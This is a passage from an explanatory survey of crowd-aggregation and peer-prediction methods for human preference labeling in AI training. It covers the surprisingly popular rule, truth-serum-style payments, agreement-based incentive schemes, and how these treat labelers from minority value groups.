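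Being well informed can also make people worse at predicting others. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a study by Mullen in which game-show contestants estimated how many people in the studio audience knew the answer to a question. Contestants who knew the answer overestimated how many others did, especially on hard questions, even though wrong estimates cost them money. A labeler who is a doctor might spot a dangerous dose in a response and wrongly expect most other labelers to notice it. The method would then give her label less weight, even though it would be among the most valuable in the dataset.

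Radas and Prelec's method can also contradict the f-variety. In their model, credible people make the same prediction whether or not they would buy, because they all know the product's quality and how others will respond to it. Predictions in a fully credible group therefore don't depend on choices, so even if the group split 50/50, its f-variety would be zero, the same as for a group of random clickers. Chen and colleagues' method assumes that people rely on their own opinions when they predict others' answers, while Radas and Prelec's assumes that credible people know enough about the crowd that their own opinions add nothing to their predictions. A developer would have to know which assumption fits a given pool of labelers before choosing between the two methods.

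Radas and Prelec's approach is easier to justify when informed people can know a fact that settles the question. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) also uses people's predictions of one another to find expertise, and does so to combine probability forecasts. A version of its method outperformed existing approaches on 500 two-answer problems at five levels of difficulty. A preference between two correct cocktail recipes involves no comparable expertise, and a labeler who predicts the vote well may only have ordinary tastes.

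## Finding a minority that is right: the surprisingly popular rule

When labelers disagree about a fact, the majority is sometimes wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the correct answer even then. As with the truth serum, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects one answer for the whole group, whereas the truth serum scores individuals. It selects the surprisingly popular answer, the one whose actual share most exceeds its average predicted share.

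Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes, and respondents predict, on average, that 75% will. "No" then has 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the rule selects it. Most people also say yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In that case, "yes" gets more votes than predicted, so the rule selects the majority answer.

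In the researchers' data, people who answered yes to the Philadelphia question expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who answered no expected to be outnumbered. Both sides were about equally confident, so giving confident people more weight didn't correct the majority's error. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* quotes Prelec explaining that such disagreement isn't noise, because some evidence is widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups.

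### Why people underestimate the correct answer

Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't, and considers the two cases equally likely. These are the numbers from the truth serum example, with "no" in place of response B. People who lean toward yes therefore predict 78% yes votes, and people who lean toward no predict 66%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% say yes, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Every prediction is a mixture of 60% and 90%, so the average prediction has to be higher than the actual 60%.

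With these predictions, the rule selects "no" whenever more than 25% of people choose it, which is also the share everyone expected before consulting their own opinion. The rule in effect replaces the 50% threshold of majority voting with this expected share.

Prelec and colleagues prove that when there are two possible answers, people on average underestimate the votes for the correct one, unless everyone chooses it. The proof has two steps:

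1. An answer gets more votes if it is correct than if it isn't, because the people who choose it are those whose evidence favors it.
2. Each person's prediction is an average of the shares in the two cases, weighted by that person's beliefs. It can't exceed the correct answer's actual share, and it falls short unless the person is certain.

The surprisingly popular rule shares the truth serum's assumptions about group size, the common prior and independence. People must also know how common each opinion would be if each answer were correct, and vote for the answer they find more probable. The "correct" answer here is the one best supported by the group's evidence, which can be false if that evidence is misleading. Some departures from the theory do little harm. For example, people who enter 50% because they find the prediction too hard only move the result toward the majority's answer.

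Votes and confidence alone can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions that look identical without them:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
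| Correct answer | No | Yes |

With three or more answers, people may underestimate several of them. Prelec and colleagues then select the answer with the highest prediction-normalized vote:

vote for k = share who chose k × sum over all answers i of (average prediction for i by those who chose k / average prediction for k by those who chose i)

In the 60/40 example, "no" scores 0.4 × (66/22 + 1) = 1.6 and "yes" scores 0.6 × (22/66 + 1) = 0.8. The ratio is two to one because people who said no gave the correct answer a probability of 0.8, and people who said yes gave it 0.4. We can compute this ratio from the formula without knowing the correct answer. The formula identifies the correct answer if the people who choose each answer give that answer a higher probability than anyone else does.

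### A statistical version

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) turns the same idea into a model that allows for errors in votes and predictions. For each question, the model estimates how common each opinion would be if either answer were true, then gives each answer a probability. On the 490 items from the original tests, it made 27% fewer errors than majority voting, and its choices didn't differ significantly from those of the simple rule. Without the predictions, its results nearly matched the vote shares, so the improvement came from the predictions.

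The model can also estimate each person's expertise when the same people answer many questions. A person with expertise I, between 0 and 1, has a chance p + I(1 − p) of receiving the evidence that favors the truth, where p is the chance for someone with no expertise. If p is 40%, a person with expertise of 0.5 has a 70% chance. The expertise estimates correlated at 0.79 with people's actual accuracy, compared with 0.74 for estimates from a model that uses only votes.

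The model has only as many kinds of evidence as there are answers, so it assumes that everyone who chose the same answer had the same reason. The truth serum's proof makes the same assumption.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the simple rule on four kinds of question.

| Question | Participants | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state's capital? | Groups of 51, 32 and 33 at MIT and Princeton | 50 |
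| Is this general-knowledge statement true? | 39 workers on MTurk | 80 |
| Is this skin lesion malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Is this artwork priced above $30,000? | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students | 90 |

The surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 items, counting each group's items separately. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. In the general-knowledge test, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of items, which left the rule little chance to overturn a majority.

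The art test shows how shared background knowledge can mislead a majority. Both groups knew that expensive works are rare, so each person hesitated to call a work expensive, and that hesitation was counted once per person in the vote. An average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that a $100,000 work cost more than $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

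These tests probably overstate how much the rule would help with ordinary labeling. Every state-capital question named the state's most populous city, which is a tempting wrong answer. The researchers also chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in pilot tests. If the majority is nearly always right, the rule can correct only a few errors but has many chances to overturn a correct answer.

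### Predicting games and elections

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the rule to the 256 games of an American football season. They first reported that it predicted 174 winners when applied to the answers of MTurk workers who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable. After another researcher alerted them to errors, they published a corrigendum that reduced this to 170, slightly fewer than the majority vote of the same workers. The rule still beat 69 of 94 media experts.

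The rule can overturn a large majority because of a small gap between the actual and predicted vote shares. In one football game, only 22% of participants picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction was that 20% would. The rule therefore picked the Browns, and the Steelers won. Even with 100 voters, chance typically moves a 20% share by about four points, so a two-point gap is weak evidence.

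Small groups make this problem worse. In the 60/40 Philadelphia example, the rule selects "no" about 99% of the time with 50 people but only about 70% with four, which is the number of labelers per item in MultiPref. These figures assume everyone makes the ideal predictions, so real groups would do worse.

*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three further studies, all preregistered, that used quizzes to identify people who knew the subject.

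| Study | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games, top quiz scorers | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races, top quiz scorers | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

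The rule did better in every group whose knowledge a quiz had confirmed, but only by 2.5 to 6.5 correct predictions, which could easily be luck. It did worst among self-rated experts. Forecasts are also harder for the rule than state capitals, because nobody knows who will win next week's game the way some people know that Harrisburg is a capital. Before using the rule on factual items, a developer should therefore check that some labelers are likely to know the answer.

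### From single answers to rankings

Labelers often rank several responses, as they did for InstructGPT. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and few people could predict what share of others will choose each one. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked participants only to rank four items and predict the most common ranking. They split these rankings into pairwise comparisons, converted each prediction into an assumed percentage and applied the rule to each pair. They set the percentages using a quarter of the questions and tested the method on the rest.

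Researchers asked 720 MTurk workers to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, and to predict how others would answer. Individual votes and predictions were each about as inaccurate as random guesses, but the surprisingly popular rule combined them into much more accurate rankings. When people gave full rankings for both their vote and their prediction, the rule also beat all the standard voting methods tested. Asking for a top choice and a predicted ranking worked better than asking for a ranking and a predicted top choice, so the results favor making the prediction more detailed if a developer can expand only one question.

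Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, extended the rule to longer lists. Their 432 participants saw five items at a time from lists of 36. The best version applied the rule within each set of five and then merged the results. It did well even when people only picked their top two items and predicted the group's top two, without ranking either pair. By fitting a statistical model to the answers, the researchers estimated that the share of experts was below 20%. They also proved that, given enough answers, the rule recovers the true order of a small set, provided that experts aren't too rare for the amount of noise in everyone else's answers.

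*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026), a public dataset of 12,384 responses from 1,152 people, provides the most recent comparison. These totals equal those of the 2021 and 2024 studies combined, so it apparently reuses their data and isn't independent confirmation. The effect of adding predictions depends heavily on the voting method and the questions. When people ranked four items and predicted the most common ranking, adding predictions raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.13 to 0.54 under one voting method and from 0.40 to 0.62 under another. When people gave only their own top choice and predicted the group's, adding predictions lowered the correlation under the second method from 0.41 to 0.38.

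The researchers suggest using the dataset to train reward models. They acknowledge that it assumes a single true ranking for each question and leaves out contested cases, which is a serious limitation for preference data.

### When no answer is true

Suppose that 40% of labelers prefer cocktail recipe B and the average prediction for B is 27%. These numbers match the Philadelphia example, so the rule selects B. But here the two cases that labelers had in mind differ only in how many people prefer B. B's higher-than-predicted share is evidence that 40% of labelers prefer it rather than 10%, which the developer already knows from the votes. It isn't evidence that B is better, and selecting B would override the 60% who prefer A.

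This can happen with real answers, as in the study of Stanford students by Ross, Greene and House. When asked whether they would sign a release for a supermarket commercial, 66% of the students agreed and 34% refused. Weighting each side's average prediction by its size gives a predicted refusal rate of about 30%. Since 34% is higher, the rule would declare refusal the right answer, although the question had no right answer.

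On a pure value item, the rule's answer can also change when nobody's values do. Suppose a parent asks who should decide whether their 15-year-old daughter goes vegan. Response A says the daughter, response B says the parents, and both give the same sound advice about nutrition. If 30% of labelers prefer B and their average prediction of that share is 20%, the rule selects B. If a news story then makes B's view seem more common and the average prediction rises to 35%, the rule selects A, even though 30% still prefer B. A model trained on these labels would learn to favor B in the first case and A in the second. The rule selects whichever view people underestimate, whatever the reason they misjudge it.

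Labelers who care about the outcome can manipulate the rule by giving false predictions. In the running example, B-holders predict 34% for B and A-holders predict 22%. If 20% of labelers prefer B, the average prediction is 24% and the rule selects A. If the B-holders all predict 0% instead, the average falls to 18% and the rule selects B. Prelec and colleagues recognize this danger on controversial topics and suggest basing payments on truth serum scores to discourage false predictions. Even if the payments made predictions honest, a view that people underestimate could still be wrong.

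Prelec and colleagues also propose using the rule when panels judge artistic merit. They asked participants in the art study whether they liked each work and how many others would, but they tested the rule only on prices. Someone who thinks that artistic or moral questions have true answers could argue that a minority may be right about them, as the people who knew about Harrisburg were. The theorem would then apply if a view attracted more support when it was true than when it was false, and if labelers knew how much support it would attract in each case. Nobody has an answer key to test either condition, and people who disagree about values are unlikely to agree on how much support to expect.

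### Splitting an item into fact and value

Many items involve both a factual question and a value judgment. If response B is surprisingly popular in the original vegan example, the combined vote can't show whether more labelers than expected believe in parental authority or more than expected think that vegetables supply plenty of B12.

The developer can instead ask about the fact separately. Suppose 70% of labelers say that unfortified vegetables supply enough B12, but labelers predict, on average, that 80% will say so. "No" is then surprisingly popular, because 30% chose it and the predicted share was only 20%. It is also correct. As in the foreign aid example, the developer can then tell labelers the fact and ask again which response they prefer.

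Looking up the answer to the vitamin B12 question would be easier and more reliable than using the rule. The rule is more useful when no good reference is available but some labelers probably know the answer, such as whether a response describes a local custom accurately. Prelec and colleagues recommend asking which answer is more likely given current evidence, since the group can't know more than its evidence shows.

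Safety items often need splitting too, because a word like "harmful" combines questions of fact and value. Whether a response would help someone build a weapon is mostly factual, while whether a chatbot should accept a small risk to help legitimate researchers is a value judgment. If the factual question is politically charged, labelers from opposing camps may start with different beliefs about the fact and about how many people share their view. In that case, the theorem no longer guarantees that the surprisingly popular answer is correct.

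## Paying labelers by agreement across many items (peer prediction)

The truth serum, the f-variety and the surprisingly popular rule all require labelers to predict one another's answers. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues object that forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and that people reason badly about probabilities, so they favor rules that use only the answers. Such rules belong to peer prediction, which pays labelers based on how their reports relate statistically to other labelers' reports.

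### Paying for a match

The simplest such rule is the payment for matching described earlier, also called output agreement. Suppose labelers mark responses as safe or unsafe, 5% of responses are unsafe, and careful labelers are right 90% of the time. When a careful labeler finds a response unsafe, the chance that it really is unsafe is only 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, because safe responses are so common that false alarms outnumber correct warnings. Another careful labeler would mark the same response unsafe 36% of the time. The first labeler would therefore match 64% of the time by answering "safe", so she earns more by withholding the warnings the developer most needs. If all labelers answer "safe" without reading, they match every time, compared with 82% of the time for careful labelers.

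In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the rule that gave peer prediction its name. The developer, who must know the labelers' common prior, uses it to turn each answer into a forecast of another labeler's answer. A proper scoring rule sets the pay. In the truth serum example, the developer would calculate that a B-holder expects 34% of others to choose B and an A-holder expects 22%, instead of asking labelers for these forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, a B-holder expects a score of −0.64 for answering B and −0.68 for answering A. An A-holder expects −0.53 for answering A and −0.56 for answering B. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even for labelers who know they are in the minority.

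Developers rarely know the prior, and another equilibrium pays labelers more than honesty does. If everyone answers A without reading, each forecast gives A a 78% chance and the other labeler always answers A, so everyone scores −0.25. Honest labelers average −0.56. According to Shnayder and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that this problem is unavoidable with two labelers, two possible answers and a single item. If a rule uses only the answers and makes honesty an equilibrium, it also has a higher-paying equilibrium in which answers don't depend on opinions.

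### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this problem by comparing labelers on several items. In the simplest version, the developer pays two labelers as follows:

1. Pick an item that both labelers judged, and pay each of them 1 if their answers match.
2. Pick another item that the first labeler judged and a different one that the second judged, and subtract 1 if those two answers match.

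Labelers who answer without reading agree as often on different items as on the same item, so the penalty cancels their bonus. The table shows average pay when A is the right answer on half the items and careful labelers are right 90% of the time.

| What the two labelers do | Match on the shared item | Match on different items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
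| One judges carefully and one clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both judge carefully and report the opposite | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Both always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The 82% is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The last row assumes that A is the longer response half the time.

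The rule also gives a labeler who finds a response unsafe a reason to say so. Each answer can earn her one bonus and one penalty. If she answers "unsafe", she has a 36% chance of a bonus and, because careful labelers mark 14% of all responses unsafe, a 14% chance of a penalty, for an expected gain of 0.22. If she answers "safe", she has a 64% chance of a bonus and an 86% chance of a penalty, for an expected loss of 0.22.

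Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that every item has a right answer, that careful labelers do better than a coin flip, and that labelers can't tell in advance how each item will be used in scoring. The developer must also pay enough to cover the labelers' effort. If judging an item carefully takes 8 cents' worth of effort, a point must be worth more than 25 cents on balanced items. When only 5% of responses are unsafe, careful labelers earn 0.06 points per item, so a point must be worth more than about $1.30.

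Like every peer prediction rule, this one has uninformative equilibria, but labelers earn nothing in them. Even a few trusted labelers can eliminate these equilibria, because a labeler gains by reading the item if her partner might be someone who answers honestly and better than chance. The developer doesn't have to know who the trusted labelers are. Under plain matching, the developer would have to identify them and pay a bonus for matching them that grows as they become rarer.

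In the last row of the table, labelers who all choose the longer response earn more than careful ones. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Its model assumes that labelers either judge the content or answer independently of it, but labelers can see a response's length without reading it. Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to Gao and colleagues, who suggest checking a random fraction of the answers against the truth, much as developers do with known-answer questions.

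The rule penalizes independent mistakes but not shared ones. A labeler who is right 80% of the time, paired with one who is right 90% of the time, earns 0.24 instead of the 0.32 earned when both are right 90% of the time. A false belief that both labelers hold makes them agree and can raise their pay.

Single payments are also noisy. A developer needs about 47 shared items, with separate items for each penalty, to distinguish a 90% accurate labeler from a random clicker with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. This assumes that the other labelers are careful and the items have right answers.

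### Answers on a scale

Many forms offer more than two answers, and exact matching then gives labelers a reason to hide part of their opinion. Suppose a form has four answers (A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better and B much better), and labelers use each a quarter of the time. Two honest labelers give the same answer on 42% of items and favor the same response on 74%. By the rule above, they earn 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.17. If both report every slight preference as a strong one, they earn 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24.

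Shnayder and colleagues prove that paying labelers for exact matches rewards honest answers the most only if, when one labeler gives an answer, a peer is less likely than usual to give each of the other answers. They checked this condition on 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five, because when one student gave a 2, a peer was more likely than usual to give a neighboring grade such as 3.

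Their own rule, correlated agreement, counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict. In the example, "A much better" and "A slightly better" now match for both the bonus and the penalty, so honest labelers earn 0.24. The developer has to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, but not how strongly. With many items, the developer can estimate this from the labels, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

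Correlated agreement guarantees that no behavior pays more than honesty and that answering without reading pays strictly less. Shnayder and colleagues call this informed truthfulness. Some lies still pay as much as honesty. Labelers who report slight preferences as strong ones earn 0.24, the same as honest labelers, so the developer can't rely on the payments to learn how strong preferences are. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to pay strictly more, which is that no two answers are positively correlated with exactly the same set of answers. The four-answer form doesn't meet this condition, but a five-point scale does if each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbors.

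### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck explain why these rules work and how to generalize them. They propose paying each labeler the mutual information between her answers and another labeler's. As with the truth serum's information scores, a labeler cannot increase this payment by randomizing or merging her answers.

For two labelers who are 90% accurate on balanced items, the version based on total variation pays 0.32, the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The standard logarithmic version pays 0.22, which falls to 0.05 if one of them clicks at random on half the items. With enough items, a labeler earns the most by being honest, whatever the others do. A labeler who becomes dishonest lowers everyone else's pay, so a group can't gain by lying together. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the same principle to training language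 models, by rewarding answers that help one model predict another's.

However, the developer has to estimate mutual information from a limited number of answers, and chance patterns make the estimate too high. With ten shared items, two random clickers would appear to have mutual information of about 0.05, as much as the half-careful pair really has. The theorems therefore assume a very large number of items.

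Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, removes this requirement with a measure that a developer can estimate without bias from a few items. For questions with two answers, four items are enough:

1. Split the four items into two pairs.
2. For each pair, count the items on which both labelers chose A, both chose B, only the first chose A, and only the second chose A.
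3. Multiply the first two counts, then subtract the product of the last two. This is the determinant of the table of counts.
4. Pay each labeler the product of the two determinants.

A determinant is 1 if the labelers agree on both items, choosing A for one and B for the other. It is −1 if they disagree on both items and each chooses A once. Otherwise it is 0. For two labelers who are 90% accurate, each determinant averages 2 × (0.41² − 0.09²) = 0.32, so the average payment is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10. A labeler who clicks randomly or always answers A earns 0 on average.

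Because the payment is a product, two labelers who consistently disagree earn as much as two who consistently agree, which matters when labelers have opposite tastes. Honesty is again the best choice whatever the others do. With C possible answers, the rule needs at least 2C items, so the four-answer form would need eight. In that form, labelers who never use "slightly better" would earn nothing, because a table with an empty row has a determinant of 0.

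Kong assumes that each labeler handles every item in the same way, and justifies this by giving each labeler the items in an independent random order. If two labelers saw the items in the same order and both answered A, B, A, B, they would earn the maximum of 1 every time.

The payments can also rank labelers by accuracy. If the items have right answers, labelers' errors are independent, and at least three labelers are informative, differences in average pay are proportional to differences in the quality of their answers. Ranking labelers takes many items, because the four-item version pays even careful labelers nothing 88% of the time. With the error rates used above, detecting a labeler who clicks at random would take about 360 items, although larger batches make better use of the data.

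| Rule | Fewest items | What the developer must know | Guarantee | Dishonesty that can pay as much as honesty, or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 1 | Nothing | Honesty is an equilibrium if labelers expect most others to share their answer | Everyone gives the same answer |
| Miller and colleagues | 1 | The prior | Honesty is an equilibrium | Everyone gives the same answer |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 3 | That honest answers are positively correlated | No equilibrium pays more than honesty | Everyone swaps A and B |
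| Correlated agreement | 3 | Which answers are positively correlated | No behavior pays more than honesty | Swapping answers, or merging some of them |
| Kong and Schoenebeck | Very many | Nothing | Honesty is best whatever others do | Everyone relabels the answers |
| Kong | 2 per possible answer | Nothing | Honesty is best whatever others do | Everyone relabels the answers |

None of the guarantees in the table covers shortcuts such as choosing the longer response.

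### Comparisons among several responses

The rules that use several items assume that the items are independent and look alike before they are labeled. Comparisons among responses to the same prompt aren't independent, because people who prefer A to B and B to C probably also prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this connection.

Suppose one labeler compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first labeler prefers A, this is evidence that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. The bonus-penalty rule pays her according to whether it does:

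| The first labeler says | The other two say | Her pay |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats B, and A beats C | +2 |
| A beats B | B beats C, and C beats A | −2 |
| A beats B | C beats both, or C loses to both | 0 |

If she says B beats A, the signs reverse. In effect, the rule rewards her for the answer less likely to complete a cycle with the other two.

The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity: if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority for A over C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models satisfies this condition whenever the scores differ. The proof also assumes that labelers initially consider each response equally likely to be the better one. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which everyone behaves the same way pays more. Random clicking pays 0, while reversing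 every answer pays as much as honesty. Chen, Feng and Yu don't rule out better-paid equilibria in which labelers behave differently from one another, but these would require complicated coordination.

Each labeler has to judge only one pair, but the developer needs at least three responses per prompt and someone to judge each pair, so the rule doesn't work on datasets with only two responses per prompt. Adding the missing comparisons multiplies the number of judgments by at most six.

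Value differences can break the transitivity condition even when every labeler is perfectly consistent. Suppose labelers form three equal groups with these rankings:

- Group 1 prefers A to B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A to B.

Two thirds of labelers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Strong stochastic transitivity would require more than two thirds to prefer A to C, but only a third do. A labeler who honestly says that A beats B earns +2 with probability 1/3 × 1/3 and −2 with probability 2/3 × 2/3, for an average of −2/3. If she lied, she would average +2/3. Across all three groups, honest labelers average −2/9 per comparison, so they would earn more by clicking at random. A reward model can't represent these preferences, just as it can't represent the earlier cycle of 60/40 votes.

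Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of people would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The main test used 249 women aged 30 to 49 from similar regions who had taken more than five minutes over their rankings. They chose this group to avoid large violations of transitivity. They report that the rule also worked in less uniform groups but warn that it may fail when preferences are highly polarized, as on political questions. Nobody in the test was paid by the rule, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the payments.

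In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) propose another payment rule for comparisons, called Acyclic Peer Agreement. In their model, labelers choose their effort and whether to report honestly. They set three goals for a payment rule, concerning uninformed equilibria, honest reporting and effort. When they presented the work, they still hoped to prove that their rule meets all three.

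### Opinions finer than the form allows

Most of these theorems assume that a labeler's opinion is one of the answers on the form. But someone who chooses "harmful" may think a response is extremely harmful or only barely harmful. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that having more possible opinions than answers can undo the incentive to be honest.

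In their main example, each labeler's private rating is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal part of the same typical size, both centered on zero. The developer tells labelers to answer "harmful" whenever their rating is above 0.1. A labeler whose rating is 0.11 knows that about half of it is personal, so her best estimate of another labeler's rating is 0.055. Because that is below 0.1, she does better under plain matching by answering "harmless". In this example, a labeler's best cutoff is always twice the one the others use. As labelers adjust to one another, the cutoff keeps rising until everyone answers "harmless". A cutoff of zero is an equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows in the same way.

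Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Kong's determinant rule and the small-group truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes are more stable. Under all three, the cutoff in the example returns to zero after a disturbance. But the developer can't choose where it settles, and a cutoff of zero means that labelers call half of all responses harmful, which is a serious problem if the developer wants them to flag only the worst 5%. It matters less when labelers compare two responses in random order, because zero then means that neither response is better. Frongillo and colleagues suggest offering more answers, such as low, medium and high, paying by correlated agreement, and converting the answers to two categories afterwards. This gives the developer more possible cutoffs, but still doesn't let them choose any cutoff they want.

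Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, allow for finer opinions by having labelers rank several responses. Each labeler earns a point for every pair of responses that she and another labeler put in the same order, and loses a point for every pair they put in opposite orders. With three responses, identical rankings earn 3 points and reversed rankings earn −3.

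This method is a form of payment for matching. Payment for matching failed on the unsafe responses because labelers knew in advance that one answer was much more common. It works here if nothing distinguishes the responses before labelers read them, and if each labeler is more likely to believe the true order of two responses than the reverse. A labeler's own view of a pair is then her best guess of another labeler's view, however detailed her opinion is. Several standard ranking models meet these conditions.

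The guarantee is also stronger than one about average pay. If the other labelers are honest, telling the truth gives a labeler at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any lie would. The rule therefore still works if she dislikes risk or if the developer pays a bonus only for scores above some threshold.

The three cyclic groups are less of a problem here than under the bonus-penalty rule. An honest labeler earns 1/3 on average against a random partner, and no other ranking pays more. Reporting the ranking of either other group pays the same, though, so she can't gain by lying but won't always lose by it.

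If all labelers rank the responses in the order they appear on the screen, they all earn the maximum payment. The researchers propose shuffling the responses separately for each labeler, and perhaps rewording them. Shuffling alone wouldn't stop labelers from all ranking the responses by length.

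## Labelers who fall into groups with different values

Most peer prediction rules assume that careful labelers resemble one another, but this fails when labelers belong to different value groups, sets of people who judge contested items by similar values. Members of a small group then disagree with most other labelers however carefully they work, so a score based on agreement makes them look careless.

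### How paying for agreement treats a minority

Suppose 80% of labelers belong to group X and 20% to group Y, and the two groups always choose opposite responses on contested items. No one makes mistakes. The developer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which pays labelers based on how often their choices match on the same items, minus how often they match on different items. Each group chooses A half the time, so any two labelers' choices on different items match 50% of the time.

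An X-member matches a random partner on 80% of shared items and earns 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 on average. A Y-member matches on 20% and earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A random clicker earns 0, more than a careful Y-member.

Most batches also contain uncontested items, on which both groups agree. If these make up a share s of the batch, a Y-member earns s + 0.2(1 − s) − 0.5, or 0.8s − 0.3, so she breaks even at s = 0.375. At that share, if her partner changes with every item, her payments follow the same pattern as a random clicker's, and scoring more items won't help distinguish the two.

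| Share of items that are uncontested | X-member | Y-member | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 37.5% | +0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.46 | +0.34 | 0 |
| 100% | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |

Even when 80% of items are uncontested, a Y-member earns only as much as an X-member who clicks at random on about a quarter of the batch. She could earn as much as a careful X-member by reporting her guess of X's view on contested items, but then the data would not record her disagreement.

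Kong's determinant rule does better here because it pays for consistent disagreement as well as agreement. If every item is contested, X-members and Y-members both earn 0.25. But if half are uncontested, X-members and Y-members agree exactly as often as they would by chance, so they earn nothing from each other. A Y-member then averages 0.05 and an X-member 0.20. Y-members still earn more than random clickers, who earn 0, but only a quarter of what X-members earn for the same work.

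### Why statistical models read dissent as error

Developers who don't pay labelers by agreement may still use it to estimate how reliable each one is. The classic method is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that every labeler has a table of error rates giving her chance of each answer for each true label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the procedure, which alternates between two calculations:

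1. Estimate the probability of each possible true label for an item. Multiply how common that label is overall by the chance that each labeler would give the answer she gave if it were true.
2. Use these probabilities to update the estimates of how common each label is and of every labeler's error rates.

The two steps repeat until the estimates converge. The method can beat majority voting when labelers make different kinds of error, because it gives more weight to a labeler with a better record.

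In the 80/20 example, the model will usually take X's answers as true. A Y-member's estimated accuracy is then s, the share of uncontested items. The model gives her votes no weight if half the items are uncontested, and counts her vote for A as evidence for B if fewer than half are.

MACE, a widely used model introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013), makes the assumption more explicit. In MACE, a labeler either tries on an item and always gives the true label, or spams and answers from a fixed habit of her own, such as usually clicking the first option. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that people who try don't always succeed, but they wanted a simple model focused on labels unrelated to the truth. MACE's competence score, θ, is the chance that a labeler is trying.

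This model can only treat a sincere minority label as spam. With two equally common answers, a labeler who tries on a share θ of items gives the true label θ + (1 − θ)/2 of the time. A Y-member who agrees with X on 80% of items therefore gets a θ of about 0.6, which implies that she spams on 40% of items, although she actually spams on none. If half or more of the items are contested, her θ is about 0, the same as a random clicker's.

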